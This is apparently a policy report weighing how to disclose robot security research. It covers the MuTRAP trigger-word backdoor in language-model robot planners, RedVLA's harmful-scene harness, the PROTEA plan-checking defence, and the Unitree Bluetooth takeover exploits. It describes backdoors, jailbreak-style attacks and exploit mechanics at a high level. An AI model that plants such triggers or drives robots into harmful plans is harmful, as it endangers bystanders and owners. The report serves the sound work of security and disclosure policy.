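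With the trigger present, planners built on seven open models produced the harmful steps between 97.3% and 100% of the time. The score gives partial credit, so a plan in which the robot finds and picks up a knife but doesn't cut anyone would count as two-thirds of a success. Partial credit makes little difference at rates this high. Without the trigger, the planners did household tasks in simulation about as well as clean planners.

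MuTRAP allows many trigger words for one robot. Older ways of choosing triggers already worked fairly well, with the worst of ten succeeding 86.7% of the time, compared with 97.5% for MuTRAP. But they often made the planner misbehave in response to random words, up to 71.6% of the time, which an owner would soon notice. MuTRAP reduced this to 2.5%. It therefore mostly improves concealment, which helps only the attacker.

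In the demonstration, the researchers asked a robot arm to serve an apple and included a trigger word. The planner produced a plan that ended with cutting a hand, and the arm carried it out with a toy knife on a toy hand. This shows that a robot with a cutting skill can execute such a plan, but it shows little about how an attacker would get a poisoned soft prompt into a real product, which is the difficult part.

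*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate language model to judge the plan before the robot carries it out. It removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, then checks one action at a time and records what has changed. It is meant to catch harm spread over many steps, such as pouring bleach into a cup and later serving coffee in it.

The researchers tested PROTEA by taking 750 harmless household plans and inserting harmful behaviours they had written by hand, rather than by using plans from MuTRAP. PROTEA helped three weaker judge models, which had missed between 21% and 49% of the harmful plans when they read each plan in one go, but it made three stronger models worse. With Grok-3-mini as the judge, reading the whole plan in one go caught 95.5% of the harmful plans, and 92.9% of the alarms were correct. With PROTEA, it caught 94.6%, and only 68.9%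 of the alarms were correct. In a real home nearly every plan is harmless, so the share of correct alarms would be lower still, and owners might well switch the guard off.

Publishing a defence with an attack can improve the balance between defensive value and misuse risk if the defence stops that attack and robot makers can install it immediately. PROTEA met neither condition when MuTRAP came out, and nobody has shown that it meets them now. It probably would catch a plan to cut a hand, because its judge checks the plan and has no backdoor of its own. But showing the plan to a good language model would probably catch it too, and RoboGuard, which also checks plans, was public a month before MuTRAP.

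PROTEA also didn't depend on the details of MuTRAP. Its test plans came from a public household simulator and the researchers' own ideas about what could go wrong. MuTRAP was a reason to build the defence, but a short warning without the method for choosing triggers could have been reason enough. The stronger argument for publishing the method is that designers of backdoor detectors need a difficult case to test against. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that existing detectors look for one dominant trigger and would struggle with many, but they left testing defences to later work.

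### What the projects released

| | RedVLA | Q-DEG | MuTRAP | PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Yes | Yes | Yes, with pseudocode | Yes, with pseudocode |
| Scenes or data | Yes | Examples on a website | Demonstrations on a website | Dataset of plans |
| Code | Yes | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| Model weights | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced |
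| Told vendors | No mention in its impact statement | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Ethics statement | Admits possible misuse | None | None | None |

The RoboPAIR team notified a vendor before publication, but none of the four projects describes doing so. This may be because they tested research models, which have no product to recall. However, they could have contacted the company behind π0.5 and the known developers of OpenVLA. An early warning could also have reached makers who had built products on those models.

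Only RedVLA has an ethics statement. Zhang and colleagues write that someone could use the tool to trigger unsafe behaviour on purpose, and that they reduce this risk by releasing it for research under a non-commercial licence. The licence seems badly suited to reducing that risk, because anyone willing to injure people with a robot will ignore it. It could also deter robot makers, whose lawyers may decide that testing a product for sale counts as commercial use. Like the licence on the chatbot toolkit OpenRT, it doesn't restrict whom a user may attack. A standard open-source licence, or written permission for manufacturers to run safety tests, would serve defenders better.

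MuTRAP has no ethics statement, although it has the clearest malicious use of the four. Al Nahian and colleagues say they want to promote secure robots, and co-author Shiqi Zhang said in a statement quoted by DeGeurin that people "can't just blindly trust LLMs with robots". This explains why they studied the problem, but not why they published the trigger method before there was a defence.

### Whether failure-finding harnesses are safe to publish

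Someone who wanted a robot to stop working could use a list of Q-DEG's failures but would hardly need it, because almost any disturbance would make today's policies fail. A disgruntled employee could make a warehouse arm fumble by moving a lamp or swapping a tablecloth. *XPolicyLab* (2026), which introduces a common interface for robot policies, reports results from RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots. The top policy there succeeded on 77.8% of attempts in tidy scenes and 1.9% in randomised ones.

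RedVLA's scenes are more worrying because they end with a robot holding a knife or putting something flammable on a stove. To use one, a malicious person has to enter the room and place the object, so, as with a spoken jailbreak, the robot may add little to what that person could do unaided. But it does let the attacker delay the harm and more easily deny causing it. The attacker can leave before the arm moves, and a knife lying on a bowl looks like an accident. An investigator would find a harmless instruction in the log and no malware.

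The program contributes only modestly to such an attack. RedVLA's first placements, before any fine adjustment, caused harm in 38.7% to 57.0% of single attempts. When Zhang and colleagues took scenes adjusted on one model and tried them on others, the rate rose by about ten points on average. The first placements were based on where the arm moves, and random positions worked less well. But a person who watched the robot repeat a task for ten minutes could probably guess where to place a dangerous object such as a knife.

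The best argument for publishing these scenes is that, unlike engineered jailbreaks, they also occur by accident, as when someone leaves a knife on a bowl. The break-even calculation earlier in the report counted only attacks, so it leaves out most of the benefit of this kind of test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a home robot meets an accidental dangerous arrangement once in 1,000 days and a malicious one once in 100,000 days. If publication made malicious arrangements ten times as common, dangerous arrangements overall would become about 9% more common. A repair that made the robot safe in a tenth of all dangerous arrangements would more than offset that increase. The result could change if malicious arrangements caused much worse injuries than accidental ones.

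This argument doesn't cover backdoors or pixel-level image attacks, since carefully optimised images don't arise by accident. It also becomes weaker as the scenes a harness tests become less like everyday life. A version of RedVLA that searched for ways to make a robot hit a child would still find some scenes that could occur by accident, but its most effective scenes would be more useful to an attacker than to someone trying to keep a child safe. RedVLA's developers wrote its list of harmful events, so they decide whether the tool they publish is better suited to preventing accidents or to planning attacks.

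On this evidence, most such harnesses seem safe enough to release in full. When the event a harness scores is a serious injury, it would make sense to give the scenes to the policy's developers first and publish the search method and overall failure rates, then release the scenes once the developers have had time to retrain. This hinders outside researchers little, because they can generate their own scenes.

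### Shared policies and common interfaces

Searching for failures takes hundreds or thousands of runs, and few attackers could do that many on a stranger's robot unnoticed. If the robot uses a policy whose weights are public, they can search on their own copy instead. RedVLA only requires running the policy and recording how the arm moves. Q-DEG also reads the policy's internal activity, which public weights make possible.

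Scenes adjusted on one model carry over fairly well to others. Those that Zhang and colleagues adjusted on OpenVLA caused harm on π0.5 in 65.4% of single attempts, slightly more than scenes adjusted on π0.5 itself. All six policies had learned the same LIBERO tasks, so the result may not hold for robots retrained for different work. But a maker can't assume a policy is safe just because outsiders don't have a copy.

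Running a harness on many policies used to require a lot of programming, because each policy uses a different format for images, joint positions and commands. XPolicyLab removes much of this work by giving each policy one adapter and each simulator or robot one client program that communicates with every adapter. As of August 2026, the project had adapters for 42 policies, including π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT. Connecting them all to three test settings takes 45 pieces of code, instead of the 126 it would have taken before. The project's code is public.

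In a small trial, six engineers connected π0.5 to a simulator. The work took a median of over five hours from scratch, about two hours with XPolicyLab, and about 30 minutes when an AI coding agent followed the project's instructions. Running a policy that already has an adapter takes about ten minutes. The same adapters work in two simulated benchmarks and on three kinds of real two-armed robot.

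*XPolicyLab* doesn't discuss security, and nobody has reported using it for an attack. But a harness with one XPolicyLab client could in principle test all 42 policies, and someone looking for an attack scene that works on many robots could keep the scenes that work on most of the policies. The interface wouldn't give that person control of anyone else's robot, so they would still have to get into the room, or get an instruction or image to the robot.

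For now, attackers are also limited by how badly these policies perform outside familiar tests. On the project's 18-task real-robot leaderboard, π0.5 came first with a success rate of 12.8%. A robot this unreliable would be hard to use as a weapon, although it could still knock things over. RedVLA's results suggest that unreliability will limit attackers less as the policies improve.

Defenders gain at least as much as attackers from XPolicyLab's common interface. A company choosing between ten policies could test them all on the same dangerous scenes in an afternoon, then repeat the tests after each update to check that a repair still works. Neither RedVLA nor Q-DEG is part of XPolicyLab, so someone would first have to write the client. The benchmarks that already use XPolicyLab rank policies by how much of each task they complete, so a policy that picks up the knife along with the bowl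 can still score full marks.

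## UniPwn and UniBLEed: two ways of disclosing flaws in the same maker's robots

Security researchers have twice published a way to take full control of Unitree robots over Bluetooth, bypassing the AI model. Both attacks are wormable, so one compromised robot can take over the next without human help. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn in September 2025, when Unitree had no fix. Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed in August 2026, after Unitree had fixed part of the flaw and paid him for the report. Such similar flaws from one maker are rarely disclosed in such different ways, though much else changed in the eleven months between them.

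### UniPwn: four months of contact, then full disclosure

UniPwn works on the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and on the G1 and H1 humanoids. All four run firmware (the robot's built-in software) based on the same code, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the flaw catalogue of INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity agency. The exploit combines a secret key shared by every robot, a login check that verifies almost nothing, and Wi-Fi settings that are not screened for hidden commands. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) called it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid, as far as the magazine knew.

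The fullest account of the researchers' dealings with Unitree is their own, *Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis* (Makris and Finisterre, 2025). According to this account, Makris found the flaw on 14 April 2025, and a third researcher, Konstantin Severov, had a working exploit by 25 April. On 14 May Finisterre emailed thirteen addresses, including sales, marketing and human resources, under a subject line that began "First, and last attempt". Unitree replied at once and mentioned a possible bounty programme. Two weeks later it created an address for security reports, but it refused to attend a demonstration or lend the researchers a robot.

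The exchange then slowed. In June the researchers also pressed Unitree about its use of open-source code, a separate complaint that probably didn't help, and Unitree asked for more time. On 20 July the company wrote that fixes would take "quarters or years" and pointed to a planned public security portal. After 25 July the researchers heard nothing more. Makris had already posted the shared key on X that month, with no visible effect on Unitree. On 20 September the researchers published everything.

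That was 129 days after the first email, longer than Project Zero's 90 days plus 30 for patching, so by the usual standards Unitree had had enough time. But the researchers' timeline doesn't show when they sent Unitree the technical details, and they seem to have spent much of the summer negotiating the terms for doing so. It is unclear how much the company knew when it estimated how long a repair would take.

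### More than a reboot

Makris told IEEE Spectrum that the published proof of concept simply rebooted the robot. Limiting what published code does is a common way to reduce misuse, and some of the exploit writers Al Alsadi and colleagues interviewed also tone down their code. A reboot is fairly harmless when a robot dog is lying on a bench, but it may be less so when a humanoid of about 90 pounds is halfway down a staircase.

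Makris and Finisterre say the release also includes a program that finds nearby robots, an Android app, support for every affected model, and a choice of ready-made actions, one of which runs any command the user likes. This puts it between a working exploit and a maintained toolkit on the release scale set out at the start of the report. They do not list a self-spreading program, so an attacker who wanted a worm would still have had to write that part. The files carry a non-commercial licence, which does no more to restrain criminals than RedVLA's licence does.

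Working code saved an attacker some effort, even though the flaw was simple. Makris's first attempt at the exploit was faulty, and Severov needed until 25 April to correct it. An attacker with only a description would probably have written a working exploit too, but it might have taken longer than an afternoon.

### When owners got a fix

On 29 September, nine days after publication, Unitree wrote on LinkedIn that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would send them out soon. This is hard to reconcile with the July estimate of "quarters or years", unless that estimate was meant to put the researchers off or the September statement was optimistic. The statement did not name UniPwn, so the fixes may have been for something else.

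On 7 October, the latest updates still did not fix the problem, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from AHA!, a hackers' group that issues official numbers for security flaws. No public record shows when a fix arrived, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-39519*, an entry in another flaw database, lists no fixed version.

In late October 2025, however, Laflamme put an older version of the firmware on a Go2, one that UniPwn could still exploit, possibly because newer versions had fixed the flaw. UniBLEed needed a key specific to each G1, so Unitree must have stopped relying on the shared key, at least on that model, by the time Laflamme found the new flaws in May 2026. There is no comparable evidence of a fix for the H1 or B2.

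Owners may also not install a fix. Posch (2026) reported in *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* that the video maker Benn Jordan found a Unitree robot dog that ran commands typed into its Wi-Fi password field. This looks like the same type of flaw that UniPwn exploits, nearly eight months after UniPwn came out, though Posch doesn't give the robot's firmware version. Posch also mentions a general distrust of Unitree's firmware updates. Owners who distrust updates, or who keep the robot off the internet for safety, will stay exposed to flaws that Unitree has already fixed.

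### The Go2 reports of February 2026

Unitree behaved differently the next time. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) describes two flaws in the Go2 that he found with a fellow researcher, Ruikai. Each let an attacker run code on the robot. The two researchers asked Unitree on 29 October 2025 where to send a report, and it answered the next day. Unitree's engineers reproduced both flaws within three weeks. On 19 November the company opened its security response centre, with an official procedure for reporting flaws, and on 24 February 2026 it sent out patches over the air. The researchers published about three days later.

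The patch came 118 days after first contact, so a researcher holding to a strict 90-day deadline would have published before the fix. One of the two flaws will probably remain in the educational version of the Go2 because of what that version is meant to allow. Laflamme's only evidence that the patches worked was Unitree's assurance.

The technical report also leaked, although Laflamme had given the private link only to Unitree. On 6 November someone passed the link on, and a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory, apparently unaware that it was confidential, posted it on X. The post came down the next day. Some exploit writers cite the risk of such leaks as their reason for withholding working code even from the vendor, and this one happened while Unitree was cooperating.

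Makris had meanwhile given up on private reports, and in the same week of February published a flaw in how Unitree protects its firmware files, along with a tool that exploits it. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) states that nobody tried to notify the company, "given past hostility to vulnerability disclosure communications". Makris's anger is understandable, but that reason was out of date, because the response centre had been open for three months and was answering Laflamme promptly. The advisory notes that there was no publicly documented way to install altered firmware on a robot without its owner's knowledge, which limited the immediate danger.

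### UniBLEed: part of the fix first

UniBLEed affects the G1 EDU, the version of the humanoid sold for research and development, with firmware up to 1.5.2, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026). An attacker within Bluetooth range could communicate with the robot without pairing. Unitree's cloud service would then send that robot's key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot. A memory error in the robot's software gave the attacker full control.

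*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Laflamme discovered the cloud flaw in May and that Unitree closed it about two months after his report. Laflamme dates the repair to between 1 July and 6 August. On 6 August Unitree paid him $5,000, of which $4,000 was for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for a second attack through the robot's chatbot. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., December 2026) puts his bounties for the work at $6,700. Unitree may have paid the other $1,700 later, but neither account explains the difference. Either sum is small for about three months' work on a robot that costs around $20,000, but Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal.

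Laflamme published on 27 August. His write-up was very detailed, and proof-of-concept scripts were available on his site, according to *Critical Active Exploitation Alert*, a post by Rescana, which sells risk monitoring. So he held back little more than Makris and Finisterre had. The difference was that Unitree had already removed a step the published attack depended on. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), an attacker now needed an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier.

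The flaws in the robot itself were still unpatched at publication. Five days later, on 1 September, Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0, which reportedly blocks the whole attack, though Laflamme has not checked. If he knew the release was coming, waiting for it would have had almost no downside.

### The two timelines and the exposure window

| | UniPwn | UniBLEed |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | Go2, B2, G1, H1 | G1 EDU |
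| Found | 14 April 2025 | May 2026 |
| First contact with Unitree | 14 May 2025 | About two months before the cloud fix |
| Fix before publication | None | Cloud service, 1 July to 6 August 2026 |
| Bounty | Discussed, none reported | $5,000 or $6,700 |
| Publication | 20 September 2025, shared key in July | 27 August 2026 |
| Code released | Exploit kit for all four models | Proof-of-concept scripts |
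| Firmware fix | Promised 29 September, absent on 7 October, no confirmed date | 1 September 2026, not checked by Laflamme |

By the break-even test set out earlier, the UniPwn release protected owners only if it shortened the wait for a fix by a larger factor than it raised the monthly attack rate. Suppose Unitree would otherwise have taken two years from its July estimate, until July 2027, which is 22 months after publication. If G1 owners had a fix by May 2026, eight months after publication, the release cut the wait to a little over a third, and it helped owners as long as it didn't triple the attack rate. If Unitree would have needed only two quarters, the fix would have arrived in January 2026 anyway, and the release could have helped only if it brought the fix forward to autumn 2025.

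An attack kit that works on four models could easily triple the rate of attacks, since almost nobody could attack these robots before. But the rate would still be very low, and neither way of disclosing the flaws may have led to many attacks.

UniBLEed is easier to judge. The published method no longer worked on a stranger's robot, so publication probably raised the attack rate only slightly, and owners waited five days for firmware that fixed the remaining flaws. Its main drawback was the delay before publication. From May until late August, G1 owners didn't know to turn off Bluetooth, and anyone else who had found the flaw could have used it against them. Makris and Finisterre left owners uninformed for a similar time, from April to September, and had no fix to offer when they published.

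Part of the improvement came from where the flaw was. Unitree could add an ownership check on its own servers, and every G1 benefited without its owner doing anything. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that SharkNinja fixed a comparable flaw in its robot vacuums the same way. Unitree could not block UniPwn from its servers, because the key was in every robot and already public. A fair comparison would therefore use the firmware fixes, which for UniBLEed took between three and four months from discovery, still much faster than the years Unitree talked about in 2025.

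### How far an infection could spread

Both sets of researchers call their exploit wormable, but there is little evidence of actual spread. Laflamme tested spread between two G1s in one room. The accounts of UniPwn mention no such test. At a hacking contest in Shanghai, developers showed one compromised robot infecting another that was offline, according to OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*. These demonstrations show that one robot can infect another nearby. How many more would be infected depends on how many vulnerable robots come within Bluetooth range of each other.

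The exposure formula counts only the first robot in such a chain. If each compromised robot infects r others on average, and r is below one, a single attack compromises about 1/(1 − r) robots in total, which is two when r is 0.5 and five when r is 0.8. If r is one or more, the infection can spread through the whole group. For a Go2 in a flat with no other robots nearby, r is near zero, but in a laboratory with a dozen G1s it might be well above one. AHA! also points out that an attacker could walk a compromised robot towards others, so distance offers less protection than it would against a compromised device that can't move, such as an office printer.

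Repairing robots helps more against a worm than against a single attack. In a large group with an r of 0.8, fixing half the robots cuts r to about 0.4, and the expected number of robots infected by one attack on an unrepaired robot falls from five to fewer than two. Unitree's cloud fix was even more effective because it stopped the published UniBLEed attack from obtaining the next robot's key.

### No known malicious use

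Nobody has publicly reported a criminal or a hostile government using either exploit. GCVE (2025), a public flaw catalogue, carries an official assessment of UniPwn that records a proof of concept but no attacks. It also marks the flaw as not automatable, which seems to conflict with claims that UniPwn could spread as a worm. But the assessment covers only one of UniPwn's four flaws, and an attacker first has to get near a robot.

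Rescana reports "active exploitation" of UniBLEed in its headline but writes in the text that only researchers are known to have exploited the flaws. Radical Notion's *Unitree Vulnerabilities* counts 13 catalogued Unitree flaws since 2022. Ten have public exploits, and none is on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

This is reassuring up to a point. If someone had made a humanoid attack people, it would have been in the news. But few owners would notice someone spying through a robot's cameras and microphones, and fewer would know whom to tell. CISA's list includes only flaws with evidence of attacks, and probably no one looks for such evidence on robot dogs. Still, a public kit for taking over police and research robots has been available for more than a year, and there has been no wave of hijackings. The most likely reason is that criminals haven't yet found a way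 to make money from hijacking robots, which could change as robots become more common.

The only documented use of UniPwn by someone other than its authors was defensive. Laflamme used it to get into his own Go2, which let him find flaws that he reported privately to Unitree.

### Whether UniPwn changed Unitree

Laflamme thinks it did. In his February write-up he describes Unitree as "clearly working to rebuild trust with the security community" after UniPwn. He dealt with the security team for months, so his opinion carries some weight, but he did not see how the company made its decisions.

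The timing partly supports him. Unitree was ignoring Makris and Finisterre at the end of July 2025, but it answered Laflamme within a day at the end of October. UniPwn came out in between and drew press coverage. According to AHA!, the US Congress was aware of it within five days. The response centre opened two months after UniPwn was published.

Yet Unitree had begun to change before 20 September. It created the security address in May, advertised for security staff around June, and told the researchers in July that a portal was on the way. In heise online's *39C3*, a report from a German hacker congress, researchers from the security company Darknavy say that Unitree only started building a dedicated security team in 2025. They meant it as criticism, but it also suggests that the team was part of a longer effort. Publication can't have caused the steps that came before it, but private pressure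 from the researchers who later published may well have, since the security address appeared after two weeks of their complaints.

Unitree may also have had a financial motive. In early September 2025, it announced that it was seeking a valuation of $7 billion in a stock market flotation. A company about to sell shares has good reason to employ people who answer security reports, whether or not anyone has embarrassed it. The flotation would explain the timing about as well as UniPwn does, and the two explanations overlap because an embarrassing exploit costs a company more shortly before it sells shares.

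humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon linked Unitree to Chinese military technology in June 2026, and that the US communications regulator put the company on a national security list in July. This pressure might have hurried the UniBLEed repair, which Unitree made in those same weeks, but it came too late to explain the company's prompt answer to Laflamme in October 2025.

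The researchers also approached the manufacturer differently. Finisterre opened with an ultimatum to the sales department, while Laflamme began by asking for the proper channel. One of Al Alsadi and colleagues' interviewees advised against mentioning a deadline in a first message, and the UniPwn correspondence could illustrate that advice. But Laflamme could write to a working security address, which existed because Finisterre had complained that there wasn't one.

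The dates suggest that UniPwn sped up a change that had already begun. Unitree's internal records could confirm or refute this, especially the dates when it approved the money for the response centre and hired its first security staff. If anyone else reported a flaw between late July and 20 September 2025 and got a quick, helpful reply, that would suggest Unitree had simply fallen out with Makris and Finisterre. If robot makers of similar size that had no public exploit opened response centres at the same time, UniPwn probably made little difference.

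Better handling of reports has not yet made the code safer. In October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another critical flaw in the Go2, which again lets an attacker inject commands into the robot's operating system. OffSeq knew of no attacks using this flaw. Its table listed no fixed version, but its automatically generated advice was for owners to install version 1.1.11.5.

### Whether publication was the only lever left

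The argument for Makris and Finisterre is that they had tried everything else. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics and has written a paper with them, told IEEE Spectrum that Unitree had ignored earlier reports. Makris and Finisterre add that Darknavy's researchers got no answer in 2022. Makris says police in Nottinghamshire, who were trying out a Go2 for armed sieges, also ignored an offer to hear about the flaw before it became public. Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like A Bad One* (2025) argues that when private disclosure fails, a public release at least lets people learn about the problem and ways around it.

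Owners could work around Unitree's flaws by turning off Bluetooth and keeping the robot on a separate network. BeyondMachines' *Command Injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree Robots* recommended both steps and called the exploit "very scary". But many of the people at risk will never read a security advisory. AHA!, which supported the disclosure, warned that compromised robots could endanger bystanders as well as operators, and bystanders can't turn off Bluetooth on someone else's robot.

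Warning owners and publishing the code were separate decisions, though both arguments tend to combine them. Hackaday's reasoning justifies the warning. A short notice with a video of a rebooting robot would have told owners to turn off Bluetooth, and it might have drawn the same journalists and politicians. The researchers also don't mention in their timeline asking a coordination centre such as CERT/CC to step in, so publishing the kit was not quite their last option. They could fairly reply that they had tried a partial release when Makris posted the key on X in July, and that it achieved nothing. But a key means little to anyone outside the field, and the post helped attackers more than it warned owners.

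A better argument for releasing the code is that owners need it. Unitree does not give ordinary buyers full control of the robot's computer, and Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real." UniPwn let skilled owners do that, and it let Laflamme start his research. But the researchers had already shared the Android app privately with testers on 5 September, in a password-protected file. They could have kept giving it to owners and researchers who asked, published the warning for everyone else, and held back the public kit until Unitree shipped a fix or a deadline they had set passed.

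## A database of robot flaws: repair rates and physical harm

Unitree's repairs are a poor guide to those of other robot makers. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of security flaws that researchers and vendors have already disclosed in robots, drones and related AI software. The security firm VicOne helped to build it. In its first analysis, which covers data up to 16 November, the group found confirmed fixes for about half of the robot flaws.

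### What the database counts

Modern Robotics & A.I. reported these figures from the analysis:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All types: attacker can strike over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| All types: attacker must touch the hardware | 8 of 1,134 | 0.7% |
| Robots: open to attack over a network, with no login or action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robots: confirmed fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
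| Robots: could seriously affect physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

For AI software, the share with a confirmed fix was 90%.

The access categories resemble those in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security agencies use to grade flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS separates flaws by whether an attacker can reach them over a network, only from nearby (for example by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth), only with a foothold on the machine, or only by touching the machine. It also records whether the attacker needs a login and whether the user has to do something for the attack to work. The 229 records missing from the top two rows are probably flaws that need a foothold.

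A basic CVSS score covers stolen data, unauthorised changes and loss of service, but not injury. The current version has an optional safety field, which scorers often leave blank. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) gives a score of 8.7 to a flaw that lets a stranger steer a robot dog, but leaves the safety field blank. The Robotic Hacking Community therefore relied on its own analysis to identify flaws that could hurt someone, and it stresses that the 81 it found are not proven attacks.

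Modern Robotics & A.I. gives no criteria for including a flaw in the database or for treating a fix as confirmed. It calls the 1,134 records "assessed", which suggests that the database holds others.

VicOne sells security for cars and robots, so it gains if robots look badly protected. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the community "vendor-neutral". According to the community's own entry on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, the researchers behind VicOne's robot laboratory organise the community's event. This connection matters little for simple questions, such as whether exploiting a flaw requires a login, but more for the safety ratings, which depend on judgement.

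### What a 49.8% repair rate means

The other 128 robot flaws have no confirmed fix, but some may have been repaired. Unitree seems to have repaired at least part of UniPwn without publishing a date or version number. Much AI software is open source, so anyone can look up the change that removed a flaw. Part of the gap between 50% and 90% may therefore come from better records of repairs.

A confirmed fix also doesn't mean owners have installed it. And the database counts flaws rather than robots, so a flaw in a few dozen research machines counts as much as one in half a million vacuums.

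The published totals don't show how many dangerous flaws remain open, which would be the most useful figure. Anywhere from none to all of the 81 flaws with serious safety effects could have fixes, because the fixed and unfixed groups each contain at least 127 flaws.

Attacks on the AI itself are mostly missing from flaw catalogues. In iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, a June 2026 report from a Taiwanese security conference, VicOne's chief executive says that attacks on sensors have almost no entries in CVE, the main public catalogue, and that attacks on models have no tracking system either. Yet half of the 58 published attacks that Liu and colleagues collected involved perception. The 90% rate for AI software probably describes ordinary coding errors in the programs around a model, since a maker can't fix a RoboPAIR-style jailbreak with a patch that others can verify.

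Earlier evidence suggests that manufacturers used to be worse at repairing flaws. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* presented a list of more than 280 flaws, which the company hoped would press manufacturers to fix flaws faster. According to *Robot Hacking Manual (RHM)*, robot makers take several years on average to deal with a newly found flaw. Those sources counted different flaws in different ways, so they can't show how much the industry has improved.

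### Shark: a repair on the maker's servers

Each internet-connected Shark robot vacuum used a digital certificate to identify itself to the manufacturer's cloud service, which runs on Amazon's servers. A researcher who goes by tokay0 found that someone with the certificate from one vacuum could also send commands to others in the same Amazon region. He tested this only on his own vacuums. He could drive the second one around and, depending on the model, watch through its camera and read its map of the home.

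SharkNinja, the manufacturer, acknowledged his report in March 2026, according to CyberInsider (2026). On 13 July, while the flaw was still unpatched, tokay0 published a technical analysis but withheld the exploit code. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, dates the patch to 20 July. SharkNinja told the review site Vacuum Wars that it had "completely addressed" the problem (*Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher*, 2026).

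SharkNinja released no repair during four months of private contact, but released one within a week of publication. It may already have been working on the repair, but the timing suggests that publicity helped. If so, a detailed warning without working code was enough to prompt the repair. Makris and Finisterre could have tried roughly the same approach with Unitree.

The repair was also unusually easy because SharkNinja only had to narrow the certificates' permissions in its own cloud account, and owners didn't have to install anything. CyberInsider reports that an older Shark vacuum already had stricter permissions, so the company had evidently set them correctly before.

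Most robot repairs take more work. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* describes flaws in another maker's vacuums that could let an attacker send them malicious updates. The flaws are in the machines themselves. The advisory lists five minimum firmware versions for seven models or series, so owners have to know which model they have and check that it has the right update.

### Vision 60: publication with no repair

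Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a rugged robot dog from Ghost Robotics. On 27 July 2026 INCIBE disclosed three flaws that Spanish researchers had found in version 5.5.0 of its controller app. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could view its cameras and control its movements without logging in. A second person with a modified app could join a session unnoticed. An attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

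INCIBE coordinated the disclosure and published the advisory anyway, noting that nobody had reported a solution. Modern Robotics & A.I. found the same note there in early December, more than four months later. Ghost Robotics may have fixed the flaws for its customers without telling INCIBE, since military suppliers have reasons to keep quiet, but buyers have no public way to check.

Updating the app alone might not be enough. If the robot accepts commands from anyone on its Wi-Fi, an attacker can keep using the old app, so Ghost Robotics would have to make the robot check who is sending commands. Publicity can hurry a company that has an easy repair, as SharkNinja had, but it does less when the repair means changing machines that customers already have, some of which are probably on networks with no internet connection.

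Publishing the warning still had some value because operators now know to guard the robot's Wi-Fi password and keep untrusted devices off the network. INCIBE described the effects of the flaws without releasing an exploit. But where a flaw is just a missing login, that description gives an attacker most of what they need, so withholding code protects owners much less than it did in the Shark case.

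### CODESYS: half the products fixed

CODESYS, a German company, makes software that other manufacturers build into industrial controllers, the small computers that run production lines and often the equipment around a robot arm. The Hacker News' *Critical CODESYS Flaw Lets Hackers Take Over Industrial Controllers Without a Password* (2026) reported in early December on a flaw that lets anyone with network access to a controller's management interface run code on the controller. CODESYS had a fixed version for 13 of the 26 affected products and planned to release fixes for the other 13, which include the Linux-based ones, later that month.

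Limes Security, the firm behind the research, reported its findings in July through a German coordination centre. It is withholding the details of exploitation until owners have widely installed the patches. But the flaw is in the same two components across the affected products, so an attacker could compare the old and new versions of a fixed product, work out what changed, and attack a product still waiting for its patch. After F5's announcement in 2021, researchers needed five days to do this. GCVE (2026) lists an earlier CODESYS flaw from the same year for which the patches for Linux-based products also came later. Releasing both sets of patches together would avoid the problem, but owners of the first 13 products would then wait longer than necessary.

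A finished patch still has to reach the affected devices. CODESYS tells customers that each device maker decides whether and when to adopt its updates. A factory then has to install the update, which may mean stopping production. The Hacker News cites a company figure of well over 10 million compatible controllers in use, though it is unclear how many are vulnerable.

The person keeping the database could fairly record this flaw as fixed or unfixed, so a repair rate can depend on that person's judgment. The research project found about 40 flaws in total, but a database of disclosed flaws can't include the roughly 30 that remain confidential while CODESYS works on repairs.

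### What changes when the machine moves

VicOne's chief executive told iThome that nobody can restore a person hurt by a robot the way they can restore a hacked server from a backup. Under the break-even calculation earlier in this report, which counts early and late attacks equally, a release would be justified if it led to two injuries in the first month and prevented four later. Many people would accept that trade, although the two people hurt early are not the ones the repair protects, and their injuries may be permanent.

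People harmed by a robot may never have chosen to be near one. A company that leaves a delivery robot unpatched endangers everyone on the pavement, in addition to the business and customer data it would risk by leaving an email server unpatched. The people on the pavement can't install the update or even find out that one exists.

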